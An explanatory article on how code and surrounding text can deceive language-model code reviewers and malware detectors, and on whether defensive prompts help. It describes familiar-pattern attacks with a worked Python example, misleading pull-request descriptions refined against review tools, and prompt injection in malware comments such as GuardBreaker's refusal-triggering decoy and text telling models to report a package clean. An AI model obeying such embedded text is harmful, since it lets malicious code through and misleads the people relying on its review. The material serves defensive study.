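# Defensive prompting against deceptive code inputs to language models

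## What are deceptive code inputs and defensive prompts?

People now often use large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, to review proposed software changes, summarise unfamiliar programs, look for security flaws and help analysts work out what a suspicious file does. A deceptive code input is code, or text attached to code, designed to make a model misjudge what the program does. A defensive prompt is an instruction from the model's user or operator meant to reduce the effect of such inputs, for example a warning that the comments may be false. Anyone who can type an instruction can add one without retraining the model or rebuilding the software around it, so it is a natural defence to try first.

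Estimates of how much code review already passes through models vary by source, and no single percentage describes the whole field. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reported a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, 47% of whom said that their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review the code that those agents wrote. GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*, a company post of March 2026, said that its Copilot reviewer accounts for more than one in five code reviews on the site. CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, and GitHub both sell AI review tools. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, found that 8.8% of the 2.83 million proposed changes they could attribute to AI agents had received at least one AI review. They leave out changes written by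 people, and they treat their counts as lower bounds because they can only detect reviews that carry a recognisable signature.

In the survey that Kerner reported, 82% said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code, and 74% said that a human always or usually verifies what an AI review tool flags. Verifying flags is a weak safeguard against deceptive code inputs, because such an input is usually designed to make the tool miss a flaw, and someone who checks only the flags won't see what the tool missed.

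### What the model receives and returns

The typical setting is a pull request, a proposal to merge a change into a project's code. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes automated reviewers that receive the diff (the lines the change adds and removes), the metadata (the title, description and commit message) and the operator's prompt, which lists what to check. At strapi, a popular open-source project, the list covers code quality and security, including input handling and authorisation logic. Some reviewers can also search the project's other files, its history and the web. Reviewers return written comments and often a recommendation to merge or reject.

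Check Point Research describes tools that help malware analysts by reading decompiled code, which is source code reconstructed from a compiled program, and explaining what the program does. In some setups, the model can also run commands on the analyst's machine. Other systems return a verdict with an explanation. A detector is any language model, or system built on one, that judges whether code is vulnerable or malicious.

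In most of these uses, the model never runs the program. Developers train a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. The model processes code the same way, so its account of what the code does is a prediction. According to *Trust Me, I Know This Function* (Bernstein, Beste and colleagues, 2025), models see many versions of common routines in training, and when new code resembles one of them, they tend to assume it does the usual thing and skip the details. Running the code would settle many questions about what it does, but this requires a working environment, tests and inputs that reach the relevant lines. Many review systems don't run the code because reading it is faster and cheaper.

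*ALIBI* (Wu and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) distinguishes two channels of information in source code, a formal channel that determines how the program executes and a natural-language channel of comments, names and documentation. A compiler ignores the comments, but a language model takes in both channels as one stream of text. It has good reason to use the second channel, since an honest comment may record something that the visible code does not show, such as a guarantee that no caller ever passes an empty value. Checking every such claim would often mean repeating an outside analysis, so the detector has to give unverified statements some weight, which an attacker can exploit.

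### Ways to deceive a model about code

The code itself can be deceptive. For example, a function may look like a standard vowel test but leave "u" out of its list of vowels. The computer follows the list as written, but a model that recognises the familiar pattern may describe the function as an ordinary vowel test, which is wrong for that one letter. Bernstein and colleagues call this tendency to infer behaviour from resemblance "abstraction bias". A familiar pattern attack exploits it by hiding a small change in a well-known routine. Unlike obfuscated code, which is deliberately hard to read and tends to look suspicious, the altered vowel test looks ordinary.

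Some deceptive inputs are false statements in the text around the code. A programmer might write in a comment that a function returns names in alphabetical order when it returns them in order of entry. Metadata can also be false, as when someone describes a change as a routine tidy-up although it alters the program's output. If the model's verdict changes with the description while the code stays the same, that is a framing effect, a term from research on human judgement. The model is still doing the task its operator gave it, but it is relying on misleading evidence.

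Prompt injection is text in the analysed material that the model treats as an instruction or that otherwise diverts it from its task. In a harmless case, a comment in a sorting program might ask the reviewer to reply with a pancake recipe. A model that complies has stopped reviewing the program without forming a wrong view of it. Prompt injection can overlap with false statements, because one comment may both assert something untrue and tell the model what to conclude. Alexopoulos and colleagues distinguish the two by mechanism. The misleading descriptions they studied shift the model's judgement without hijacking its instructions.

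### GuardBreaker

ESET, a Slovak security company, found a real example in a script that UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned hacking group, used in the early stages of an attack on a target in Ukraine. The script downloads and installs MATCHBOIL, a loader that only this group uses and that delivers further malware. One of the script's comments contains a decoy request for help with building a nuclear weapon. The comment has no effect when the script runs. ESET named the technique GuardBreaker and classed it as a very simple attempt at prompt injection. Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* (2026) reported the discovery on 31 August, and ESET's full report followed on 10 September, according to ITmedia's *マルウェアに「核兵器の作り方を教えて」 AIによるコード解析を止めさせる新手口「GuardBreaker」*.

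ESET observed the script, its comment and its payload, but inferred the comment's purpose. It concluded that the group, UAC-0099, wanted to trigger the safety guardrails of a model-based scanner so that the scanner would refuse to continue before it reached the malicious code. ESET also took the comment as a sign that the group expected an AI system among the target's defences, noting that in other recent attacks it had checked for processes belonging to IDA and Wireshark, two established analysis tools. The inference seems sound, given that the comment does nothing else. ESET does not name a scanner that the comment stopped, so the case is good evidence that attackers try this but very little evidence about how often it succeeds.

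UAC-0099 was not the first to try this. In June, Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026) had described spyware that opened with a long comment containing fake system instructions and forbidden subject matter. ESET lists related cases from software packages, including one with embedded text that told any model to report the package as clean. Another contained masses of repeated text, apparently to use up the amount a model can read at once.

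Whether a refusal helps the attacker depends on how the software around the model handles it. The malware gets through if the software records the file as having no findings, but if the software sends the file to an analyst, the comment has drawn attention to the malware. ESET therefore recommends further checks when the model doesn't answer.

### What a defensive prompt asks of the model

The simplest defensive prompt warns the model that the code may be deceptive, and sometimes describes the trick. Bernstein and colleagues tested such warnings against familiar pattern attacks. To succeed, a warning has to make the model work out what each line does instead of assuming that a routine works as usual. The model has to do this at the right line, and the person writing the warning generally does not know which line that is. Making the model more suspicious in general would not be enough, because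 it would also raise more false alarms on sound code.

A more specific defensive prompt gives the model a rule about what to trust. Wu and Nita-Rotaru tried a rule that declares all comments untrusted and tells the detector to base its verdict only on the code it can observe. The comments remain in the input, so the model must read them and then ignore them. Such a rule is little help against the altered vowel test, where no comment is false.

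Wu and Nita-Rotaru also tested a reasoning procedure, instructing the detector to reach a verdict from the code alone and to revise it later only if it finds a genuine mistake in its own analysis. This requires the model to keep its early verdict independent of comments already in the input, and then to distinguish a real mistake from a persuasive claim that it made one.

The remaining option is to tell the model to undo a known alteration. In *Transfer Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models on Coding Tasks*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested this on programs that behaved as before but now contained misleading names, superfluous print statements and branches that never execute. The models had to choose the right name for each function from a list of 500. The defensive prompts gave examples of altered code and instructions for reversing the changes. On GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading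 model, the attacks succeeded 21% of the time without the defence and 14% with it. The rate dropped to 4% when a model wrote the defensive prompt after seeing pairs of altered and original code. The defence requires the model to recognise the alteration and remove it without changing the rest of the program, and the operator must know beforehand what kind of alteration to expect. Zhang and colleagues took their altered programs from an attack on a much smaller model, so nobody had adapted them to the defence.

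GuardBreaker fits awkwardly into this scheme. A rule about trust might lead a model to treat the decoy request as part of the specimen instead of answering it. But if a separate safety filter blocks the file before the model responds, the prompt's wording probably makes no difference.

### How tests score attacks and defences

The counts in this table are invented for an imaginary detector that examines 100 vulnerable and 100 sound programs. The attacker tampers only with the vulnerable programs, and the detector still misses any flaw it would have missed without the attack.

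| Invented example | Vulnerable programs flagged (of 100) | Sound programs flagged (of 100) | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defensive prompt, no attack | 80 | 20 | – |
| No defensive prompt, fixed attack | 40 | 20 | 40 of 80 = 50% |
| No defensive prompt, adaptive attacker | 16 | 20 | 64 of 80 = 80% |
| Defensive prompt, no attack | 88 | 45 | – |
| Defensive prompt, fixed attack | 66 | 45 | 22 of 88 = 25% |
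| Defensive prompt, adaptive attacker | 22 | 45 | 66 of 88 = 75% |

The detection rate is the share of vulnerable samples that the detector flags, 80% in the top row. The false-positive rate is the share of sound samples that it flags, here 20%. The attack success rate is the share of the detector's correct judgments that become wrong when the attack is added. It therefore excludes the 20 flaws that the imaginary detector misses even without the attack.

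Before any attack, the defensive prompt raises the detection rate by 8 points and the false-positive rate by 25. The prompt mostly makes the detector quicker to flag any program. In this example, it also worsens the detector's discrimination, which is its ability to tell vulnerable code from sound code. A detector that flagged every program would have a perfect detection rate but no discrimination.

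Real detectors can come close to that. When Alexopoulos and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 a neutrally worded prompt, it flagged 95.7% of files with a known vulnerability and 88% of the corresponding files in which developers had fixed it. Not all of the alerts on fixed files were false alarms, since 57.5% of those in a manually checked sample pointed to another real bug. The 95.7% also overstates how often the model found the known vulnerability, because in 46% of its flags on vulnerable files, the explanation named an unrelated problem.

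A fixed attack is one that the attacker prepares without regard to the defence and does not revise. In the table, the defensive prompt cuts the fixed attack's success rate from 50% to 25%. An adaptive attacker revises the attack after seeing how the defended system responds. The same prompt lowers the adaptive attacker's success rate only from 80% to 75%, so testing it against only the fixed attack would have made it look successful.

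It is often practical for attackers to adapt their inputs to a project's review tool. An attacker who knows which tool the project uses can rehearse against a private copy indefinitely, while the project sees only the final version. Alexopoulos and colleagues put the average cost of one round at under two dollars. In their tests on two widely used review tools, Claude Code and CodeRabbit, misleading descriptions from fixed templates almost never changed a verdict, but descriptions that a model kept revising in response to the reviews nearly always did.

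## How can familiar-looking code mislead a language model?

Abstraction bias comes from predicting what familiar code does without tracing each step. An experienced programmer doesn't trace every comparison in a standard sorting function, and a language model can often predict the function's result the same way. This shortcut usually works, but it fails when someone has changed an operator or left out a character. Bernstein and colleagues presented their work on this bias at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS) in February 2026.

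### How one missing letter changes the reading of a program

The vowel test from Bernstein and colleagues uses a string of letters that contains a capital "U" but no lowercase "u". The program below adds an invented branch to that test.

```python
def is_vowel(c):
    return c in "aeioAEIOU"

price = 10
if is_vowel("u"):
    price = 0
print(price)
```

The function looks for "u" in the string, doesn't find it and returns false. The program therefore skips the line that sets the price to 0, and prints 10. A model that mistakes the function for an ordinary vowel test treats the result for "u" as true, follows the branch and predicts that the program prints 0.

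The missing letter would hardly matter to a reviewer on its own, but a branch depends on it, so the model misreads everything that depends on that branch. Bernstein and colleagues describe how an attacker can use this to make a model think that code runs when it never does, such as a safety check that makes the program look secure, or to make the model overlook code that does run.

They also give a formal condition. Let P be a familiar routine called with a fixed input, and P′ the same routine with a small change. P′ is deceptive for a model f if

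exec(P′) ≠ exec(P) and f(P′) ≈ f(P),

where exec is what happens when the computer runs the code and f is the model's account of it. In the example, exec(P) is true and exec(P′) is false, while the model's answer is true in both cases. Because the condition refers to a particular model, a change that deceives one model may fail on another. The ≈ sign sets no threshold, so in practice Bernstein and colleagues repeated each question and counted how often the model was wrong.

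A familiar pattern attack puts P′ into a host program x, where its result decides whether some target code t runs. The definition has three parts:

1. With the unaltered routine, t would run and the program would behave differently from x.
2. With the altered routine, t does not run and the program behaves exactly like x.
3. The model gives the same account of both versions, and this account differs from its account of x.

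In the example, x is a program that prints 10, and t is the line that sets the price to 0. After the attacker inserts the routine, the host program still does what it did before, so its existing tests should still pass. The routine misleads only a reader who assumes it has its usual meaning.

### Testing the attack without a defence

Bernstein and colleagues measured this effect by asking models to predict a program's output and comparing the answers with the real output. They had language models write 50 Python functions for tasks such as data validation, arithmetic and text processing, then dropped any function that the tested models got right less than 65% of the time before it was altered. Into the rest they inserted the first ten deceptive patterns that an automated search had found using OpenAI's GPT-4o. They ran every combination of function and pattern ten times on GPT-4o, Anthropic's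 Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which gives up to 5,000 answers per model on altered code. Because the models tended to write out their reasoning first, another model extracted the final answer from each response.

The three models averaged 89.1% accuracy on the clean programs and 16.7% on the programs with an altered routine. GPT-4o did worst on the altered programs, at 8.9%, followed by Claude at 17.1% and Gemini at 24.1%.

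As a control, the researchers also inserted the same routines unaltered, in a way that left the program's output unchanged. Accuracy was then 86.3%. This figure is needed to interpret the drop to 16.7%, because any inserted routine makes the program longer and gives the model more to work out. A model that can't calculate the fifth prime number will fail on a program that depends on it, whether or not anyone has tampered with the calculation. The extra work lowered accuracy by about 3 points, and the small change accounts for the remaining 70 or so.

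The control also allows a rough estimate of the attack success rate. Of the cases that the model got right in the control, it got at least about 81% wrong when the code was altered. This minimum assumes that every case it got right on altered code was also one it got right in the control.

A high score on the unaltered control routines does not show that the models could have traced the altered versions if they had tried, because recalling the usual result and tracing the code line by line give the same answer on an unaltered routine. Bernstein and colleagues give another example in their conference slides, a routine for the n-th prime number that returns a result one too low. For the fifth prime, it returns 10 instead of 11. If the program then checks whether the result is 10, a model that recalls 11 goes wrong, but so does a model that tries to count and arrives at 7. Accuracy alone can't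 separate the two errors, so one would have to look at which value the model named.

Still, random slips do not explain the overall result well. If the models had guessed at each branch, they would have been right about half the time, and they did much worse. The search also kept a pattern only if GPT-4o predicted the unaltered routine's output, which is the mistake one would expect from abstraction bias.

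Because of that selection, the 16.7% covers only alterations that had already fooled GPT-4o. It is weak evidence of how often a model would miss an arbitrary mistake in a familiar routine, or of how well these models understand ordinary buggy code. The selection is reasonable for a security estimate, since a real attacker would also keep only the alterations that work. There were only ten patterns, though. Thousands of repeated answers make the figure precise for those ten, but it is much less certain for familiar routines in general.

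### Other languages, models and tasks

Bernstein and colleagues then translated the Python patterns by hand into C, Rust and Go. They kept the hidden error but used each language's normal constructs, so a string search in Python might become a switch statement. The table shows how accurately the models predicted output.

| Language | Clean code | Unaltered routine added | Altered routine added | Lowest and highest model on altered code |
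|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 89.1% | 86.3% | 16.7% | GPT-4o 8.9%, Gemini 24.1% |
| C | 70.9% | 79.5% | 24.6% | GPT-4o 21.7%, Gemini 26.1% |
| Rust | 77.7% | 78.9% | 19.3% | Claude 9.2%, Gemini 36.4% |
| Go | 85.1% | 79.0% | 21.8% | Claude 14.6%, Gemini 26.7% |

The effect is large in all four languages, so it does not depend on the exact text of the Python routines. In the C row, adding the unaltered routine raised accuracy by almost 9 points, and for Claude alone from 62.0% to 80.3%. Extra code should not make a program easier to predict, so differences of this size between the clean and control columns probably mean little. The drop on altered code is several times larger.

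The table also shows that the patterns transfer between models. All of them came from a search on GPT-4o, yet in Rust and Go, Claude did worse on them than GPT-4o did. An attacker therefore doesn't need to know which model a project uses. In the slides, Bernstein and colleagues attribute the transfer to similar training data, which is plausible. But they did not compare models trained on different data, and the companies that make these models publish little about their training data.

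The patterns also carry over between programs, since the search did not use the 50 test programs. A list of known altered routines for the reviewer to check against would be an incomplete defence, however long it grew. In a search of 1,000 attempts, Bernstein and colleagues found 81 working patterns in textbook algorithms and 88 in routines modelled on real projects. Most attempts failed, some because the change had no effect when the code ran. New patterns kept turning up at a steady rate until the end of the search, and each cost a few cents to find.

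Few people use a reviewer to predict a program's output, so Bernstein and colleagues also tried two other tasks. The first was to summarise web pages from their source code. The models correctly left out text that a visitor would never see in 65.5% of cases with the unaltered routine, and in 12.0% with the altered one. The second was to rewrite programs so that they seemed to come from a different developer. The share of rewritten programs that still worked as intended fell from 84.3% to 49.7%. This effect was smaller and varied much more between models. GPT-4o's rewritten programs still worked 71.9% of the time, compared with 31.5% for Claude's.

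### Do the names cause the error?

A function name like `is_vowel` describes what the function does, so the models might have been relying on the name and largely ignoring the code. To check this, Bernstein and colleagues replaced every identifier (function or variable name) in the inserted routines with a random string. They report that the attack success rate then rose from 11.7% to 18.9%.

The 11.7% and 18.9% are almost certainly model accuracy on altered code, mislabeled as "attack success." Taken literally, the label would mean that the attack failed more than 80% of the time, which contradicts the main experiment, where every model was wrong on more than 75% of the altered Python programs. Earlier in the paper, Bernstein and colleagues define "success rate" as the share of answers that match the real output. The control figures they give beside these two, a fall from 95.2% to 87.6%,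 are also plainly accuracies.

On that reading, the share of wrong answers fell from about 88% with the original names to about 81% without them, so the names contributed a little to the deception. The starting figures differ from those in the main experiment, so the two tests probably used different models or programs, and a gap of 7 points is too small to determine exactly how much the names contribute. Whatever the exact amount, the models can still be wrong about a routine when its names don't indicate its purpose.

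### Is abstraction bias the cause?

The behaviour fits the proposed explanation well, since the errors appear when the familiar routine changes and persist after translation and renaming. But Bernstein and colleagues observed only the models' answers. They hypothesise that stored representations of an algorithm become active as soon as the model detects its outline. Outsiders can't check this inside GPT-4o, Claude or Gemini because the companies have not released the models' weights.

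The hypothesis does not yet explain why prime tests and vowel tests were easy to turn into deceptive patterns, while routines that approximate π were often harder. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the model has to be confident about what a routine is before it takes the shortcut. That may be right, but they have no independent measure of this confidence, so nobody can predict which routines are vulnerable.

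It is unclear whether the model fails to detect the altered detail or detects it but fails to use it. A defensive prompt is more likely to help in the second case, and the rewriting test offers weak evidence for it. GPT-4o gave the correct output for altered programs only 8.9% of the time, but it usually preserved their behaviour when it rewrote them, so the altered detail often carried over into the new version. However, it may have copied the detail without working out its effect.

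More direct evidence comes from probes, which are small classifiers that researchers train to read information from a model's internal activity. *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (2026) tested probes on 147 vulnerable functions, each paired with its repaired version. The probes scored the vulnerable version as more suspect in 61–67% of pairs, depending on the model, compared with 50% expected by chance. When the same models had to write a verdict, they gave the same word for both versions in most pairs. The models' internal activity therefore contained some information about the difference that was missing from what they wrote, although 61–67% is a weak signal.

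Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Brewing into Resolution*, studied how a correct answer develops as a language model processes its input through a series of layers. At each layer, they tested whether a probe could recover the output of a short program, and whether the model's remaining layers could produce that answer without seeing the code again. In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, an open model for programming, the probe could read the answer an average of 10.7 layers, or about 38% of the model's depth, before the model could use it. In some cases the answer never became usable, and in others later layers corrupted it.

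Neither study used altered versions of familiar routines, so they show only that a model can hold information about code that its answer doesn't reflect. A good next experiment would be to apply the method of Chen and colleagues to the vowel test. If the correct value for "u" appeared in the middle layers and the familiar value then replaced it, that would be strong evidence for abstraction bias as Bernstein and colleagues describe it. If the correct value never appeared, the model may be unable to trace the code and fall back on recall instead.

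Familiarity can also override rules that a model has been given explicitly. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026) tested whether models could apply the formal rules of a programming language to programs. The models did especially badly when the rules required them to set aside the familiar meanings of symbols. Although they had the correct rules, they still relied on what they had learned in training. In this test the familiar element was a keyword, whereas the renaming test points to the structure of a whole routine.

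### Do newer models make the same mistake?

As of October 2026, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash are several generations behind current models, so their scores aren't reliable estimates for a reviewer in use today. No independent group seems to have published a direct replication of the attack on newer models.

Bernstein and colleagues later ran more tests themselves. Their slides report that altered routines also misled some reasoning models, and that attacks on the coding assistants Cursor and GitHub Copilot, both running on GPT-5, succeeded up to 97% of the time with code from 50 leading GitHub projects. The 97% figure is the attacker's best result and doesn't show the average, but it makes it unlikely that the problem disappeared with the models of 2024.

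The closest independent evidence is about code summaries. Khatib, Vasilescu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code*, made small changes to programs' behaviour and asked a model to explain the original and changed versions in plain English. A person then checked whether the two explanations revealed the change. Across 150 changes to 50 human-written programs, explanations from an early version of GPT-4 revealed 49.3% of the changes, and those from GPT-5.2 revealed 85.3%.

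Many of GPT-4's failures look like abstraction bias. In one program, the researchers removed a line that advances a counter during a merge sort, a standard sorting method, and the summary still described the counter as advancing. In another, they changed a division into a multiplication, and the summary still described a division. In other failures, the summary was too general to mention the changed line, so the 49.3% doesn't measure the bias alone. GPT-4 also described a program as printing wallet balances when it actually printed the contents of customers' shopping carts under the label "Wallet". Wording inside the code can evidently mislead a model, although random names made little difference in the experiment by Bernstein and colleagues.

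GPT-5.2's improvement is large. In more than 48% of the cases where it caught the change, it explicitly called the code wrong, using words such as "bug" or "incorrect". Knowing how a routine normally goes can evidently help a model notice a departure from it, so the familiarity that causes abstraction bias may also help better models avoid it. Khatib and colleagues suspect this too, but caution that a model may succeed this way without reasoning deeply about the code.

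Their comparison also favours the newer model in two ways. First, most of the 50 programs are single functions. In a separate test, GPT-4's rate fell from 76.5% on single functions to 17.3% on programs that run several threads at once, and they did not repeat that test with GPT-5.2. Second, and more important for security, nobody chose the changes to be deceptive. GPT-5.2 still missed 22 of the 150 changes, and an attacker who can test changes in advance would use only those it misses.

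## Does warning the model about tampered code help?

Warning models about familiar pattern attacks didn't help when Bernstein and colleagues tried it. The models correctly predicted the output of altered programs 16.7% of the time, both with and without the warning. In 2023, prompts against a different kind of tampering had worked much better, cutting one attack's success rate on GPT-4 from 21% to about 4%. Those prompts told the model what to remove from the code, and a reader could remove it without working out what the program does.

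### The warning and its effect

Bernstein and colleagues repeated their main experiment, in which GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash predicted a program's output, with a warning before every question. In the main text, they describe a detailed instruction that explains the attack, gives an example and stresses that the model should verify the logic instead of relying on familiar structure. The prompt printed in their appendix is less detailed. It has one sentence on how models sometimes skip over bugs in familiar code and assume that the output is correct, an example, and one sentence on how an adversary could exploit this. It ends with an instruction to examine all code critically, return the accurate output and not fall for the attack.

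The prompt's example shows an original snippet beside a copy with one condition reversed, which makes the change easy to spot. In the actual task, the model sees only the altered version, so it can compare the code only with its memory of the usual routine, and that memory misleads it. The prompt also doesn't give a method for checking a routine, such as tracing it with the actual input, or mention that a later branch may depend on the result.

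The table shows how often each model predicted the output correctly. The unaltered routines are the control from the main experiment.

| Model | Altered routine, no warning | Altered routine, warning | Unaltered routine, no warning | Unaltered routine, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.9% | 8.3% | 93.5% | 92.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.1% | 14.8% | 77.2% | 82.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.1% | 27.0% | 88.2% | 90.9% |
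| Overall | 16.7% | 16.7% | 86.3% | 88.8% |

On altered code, Gemini's gain of 2.9 points cancels the small losses of the other two models. None of these changes means much, because the test used only ten altered routines. If the warning had helped a model avoid being fooled by one more of them in every program, its score would have risen by about 10 points, and no model's score changed by even a third of that. The minimum attack success rate, estimated as before from the control and attacked scores, was also about 81% both with and without the warning.

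Accuracy on unaltered routines rose by 2.5 points overall, mostly because of Claude. Perhaps the warning made the models calculate more carefully, which helped with ordinary arithmetic but not with the altered routines.

The rise could hide false alarms, because this test does not penalize them. A model that wrongly treats a sound routine as tampered with and recalculates its result still gives the right output. In a code review, the same mistake could lead it to flag sound code.

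Bernstein and colleagues call this test an "adaptive adversary" evaluation. The adversary is the model's user, who learns of the attack and warns the model. They use the word this way because familiar pattern attacks also have protective uses. For example, a website owner might plant altered routines to confuse models that copy the site's content, which makes whoever runs those models the adversary. In the terms used here, the test evaluates a defensive prompt against a fixed attack, since nobody revised the altered routines to get past the warning.

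That makes the negative result stronger, because the warning failed even against routines chosen without any regard to it.

### Could a better warning work?

Bernstein and colleagues conclude that prompting alone cannot easily remove abstraction bias, and that the attack exploits something deep in the model rather than "a simple failure to follow instructions". In their conference slides, they call the bias a deep structural flaw. The experiment is good evidence that a short, general warning was not enough for models of that generation, but much weaker evidence about prompting as a whole, because they tested only one wording on three models that are now old.

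The models could reason step by step before answering, with or without the warning. This somewhat supports the pessimistic reading, since neither the chance to reason nor the request to examine the code critically prevented their mistakes. But a model can reason step by step without tracing the code. For the altered vowel test, it could write that the function checks for vowels, that "u" is a vowel, and that the function therefore returns true. It would get the wrong answer because it never checked the list of letters in the code.

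A stricter prompt could require the model to copy out the letters in the list, compare each one with "u" and only then state the result. The model would then at least have the incomplete list in front of it when it decides. It might still fail, because traces of long loops are lengthy and leave room for slips, and because the model might write a trace that leads to the answer it already expected. Bernstein and colleagues did not test such a prompt, so their result does not rule out that it would help.

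The experiment also does not separate a deep bias from a failure to follow instructions. A warned model might ignore the prompt and skip the altered line, or it might follow the prompt but miscalculate because it lacks the ability. The best evidence for abstraction bias would be a model that copies the altered list correctly but still gives the usual result. The models' written reasoning could help distinguish these cases, but the published scores cover only the final answers.

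The slides also label the two 16.7% figures "detection", but they are the share of outputs the models predicted correctly, and the models were never asked to detect anything. A model might do better if asked directly whether a routine departs from its standard form. In the code summaries that Khatib and colleagues studied, GPT-5.2 often said that changed code was wrong, even though it had not been warned.

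### Prompts that undo a known alteration

The more successful prompts come from a 2023 preprint by Zhang and colleagues and its later conference version, *Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models on Coding Tasks* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024). The models are now only of historical interest, but the prompt design is still instructive.

In the naming task described earlier, Zhang and colleagues used 1,000 Python functions that a small model built for this task had named correctly. The attack altered each function in up to five places. It could rewrite true and false values in a roundabout way, in addition to using the misleading names, print statements and branches that never run.

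The ordinary prompt showed the model some clean functions with their correct names, and one defensive prompt added the same number of altered functions, also correctly named. Another told the model to remove the false branches and the print statement before choosing a name. Zhang and colleagues first tried this in two steps, asking for the cleaned code and then for the name. On a sample function, GPT-4 removed everything the attack had added, while GPT-3.5 left one inserted line behind. In other cases, the model restored the code but still chose the wrong name. They later merged the steps to save queries, so the model no longer wrote out the cleaned code.

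GPT-4 wrote two more versions of the instruction. For the first, it received pairs of original and altered code and had to work out what had changed. It wrote a prompt to remove "extraneous and unnecessary lines or elements". For the second, it also received information about the possible alterations, which it listed in its prompt: print statements, dead code, replaced values and changed names. Unlike the hand-written instruction, both prompts required the cleaned code to be valid and to keep its original logic.

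The table gives each prompt's error rate on altered functions, then on clean ones. Both rates count only functions that the model had named correctly without any defence or attack, so the error rate on clean functions with no defence is zero by definition.

| Model | No defence | Added examples | Hand-written removal instruction | Model-written, from examples | Model-written, alterations listed |
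|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 29.5% / 0% | 30.2% / 6.4% | 24.7% / 7.4% | 10.5% / 10.3% | 6.1% / 5.7% |
| GPT-4 | 21.0% / 0% | 14.6% / 8.1% | 16.6% / 8.2% | 4.3% / 4.6% | 3.9% / 5.0% |
| Claude Instant | 25.1% / 0% | 9.7% / 9.5% | 19.2% / 20.3% | not tested | not tested |
| Claude 2 | 23.0% / 0% | 10.9% / 13.4% | 21.0% / 17.6% | not tested | not tested |

With the model-written prompts, the models made about as many mistakes on clean functions as on altered ones, so the tampering had almost no effect. The remaining errors seem to come from the change of prompt. This also explains how Zhang and colleagues can claim in the preprint that the prompt built from examples stopped the attack from having any effect, while reporting error rates of 4.3% and 10.5%.

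The gap between the error rates on altered and clean code can shrink because the model gets worse on clean code. This is mostly how the removal instruction closed the gap for Claude Instant. The model's error rate on altered functions fell by 6 points, but it misnamed a fifth of the clean functions it had previously named correctly.

Even the best prompt can lower overall accuracy if most code is unaltered. With the list of alterations in the prompt, GPT-4 gained about 17 correct answers per 100 altered functions and lost 5 per 100 clean ones. At those rates, the prompt would improve overall accuracy only if more than about 23% of functions had been altered, and few projects receive tampered code that often. These figures somewhat overstate the harm to clean code, because they leave out clean functions that GPT-4 got wrong without the list and may have got right with it. An operator may also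 care far more about a missed attack than about a wrong name.

The researchers also tested CodeLlama, a small open model from Meta, and both hand-written defences made it worse. It had named only 9% of the clean functions correctly, largely because it wrote long explanations when asked for one word, so its results are weak evidence about the defences.

### Why naming the alteration may help

A branch whose condition is plainly false is dead code, so removing it doesn't change the function's behaviour. A model told to look for such branches can recognise them by their form, without knowing what the rest of the function is for. The prompt therefore gives the model a small editing task instead of a vague instruction to be careful, and GPT-4 did this task well.

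The altered vowel test has no such mark. Its list of letters looks odd only to a reader who compares it with the usual list, and the computer runs the list as written. An instruction to restore the original code could even help the attacker, because the model would put the missing "u" back, conclude that the function returns true for "u", and predict a price of 0 when the program prints 10. Zhang and colleagues could safely ask for restoration because their alterations never changed a function's result. A familiar pattern attack depends on changing the result, so their prompts can't simply be reused against it.

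The nearest equivalent would be an instruction to do a specific task, such as calculating the return value of every function that a branch depends on, using only the code as written. This is harder than deleting a print statement because the model has to calculate each value correctly, and a large program requires many such calculations.

It is less clear how precisely the prompt must describe the alteration. On GPT-4, the general request to remove unnecessary lines had an error rate of 4.3%, close to the 3.9% for the full list. On GPT-3.5, the gap was wider, at 10.5% for the general request and 6.1% for the list. Weaker models may need more detail, but two models are too few to establish that. The general request also stated that the code had been altered, which a reviewer of ordinary contributions usually doesn't know.

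Prompt wording alone can't explain the contrast between the two sets of experiments. Bernstein and colleagues asked for a program's exact output, while Zhang and colleagues asked for a plausible name, which a model can often guess from part of the code. The attacks also differed greatly in strength. Altered routines misled GPT-4o in at least 90% of the cases it got right in the control, compared with 21% for GPT-4 in the naming task. Isolating the effect of the prompt would require testing a general warning and a specific instruction against both attacks on the same model. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

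### When the operator does not know the alteration

Zhang and colleagues assume that the defender knows what kinds of change the attacker can make and has samples of altered code with the correct answers. They call this assumption standard in research on such defences. It may hold for a company that keeps seeing the same trick, but a project that accepts code from strangers does not know which kinds of change to expect.

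In the conference version, Zhang and colleagues added a second attack, in which a language model writes print statements that suggest the wrong purpose for the function. With five insertions, it succeeded against GPT-4 21.9% of the time without a defence. The prompt that listed the alterations, which had worked best against the first attack, did not reduce this rate (22.2%). The prompt built from examples reduced it to 17.9%, the hand-written removal instruction to 12.7% and the added examples to 8.8%. On GPT-3.5, the attack succeeded 50.9% of the time without a defence and between 38.9% and 43.3% with one.

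The prompt already covered this alteration, because its list included added print statements. The failure may come from the word "added", which requires the model to decide which print statements belong to the original function. A plausible message may look as if it belongs. The hand-written instruction required less judgment because it told the model to remove the print statement. This would explain the results for GPT-4 but not for GPT-3.5, on which the two prompts did about equally badly. The figures are also somewhat erratic. With the added examples, GPT-4 did better against five insertions than against a single one, which succeeded 14.9% of the time.

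An operator who doesn't know how the code was altered could ask the model to ignore anything that looks unnecessary. The model would then have to determine which code never runs, and familiar pattern attacks cause errors in that judgment. A mistake does little harm when the task is naming a function, but it could be serious in a security review, where the model might ignore the code that most needs attention.

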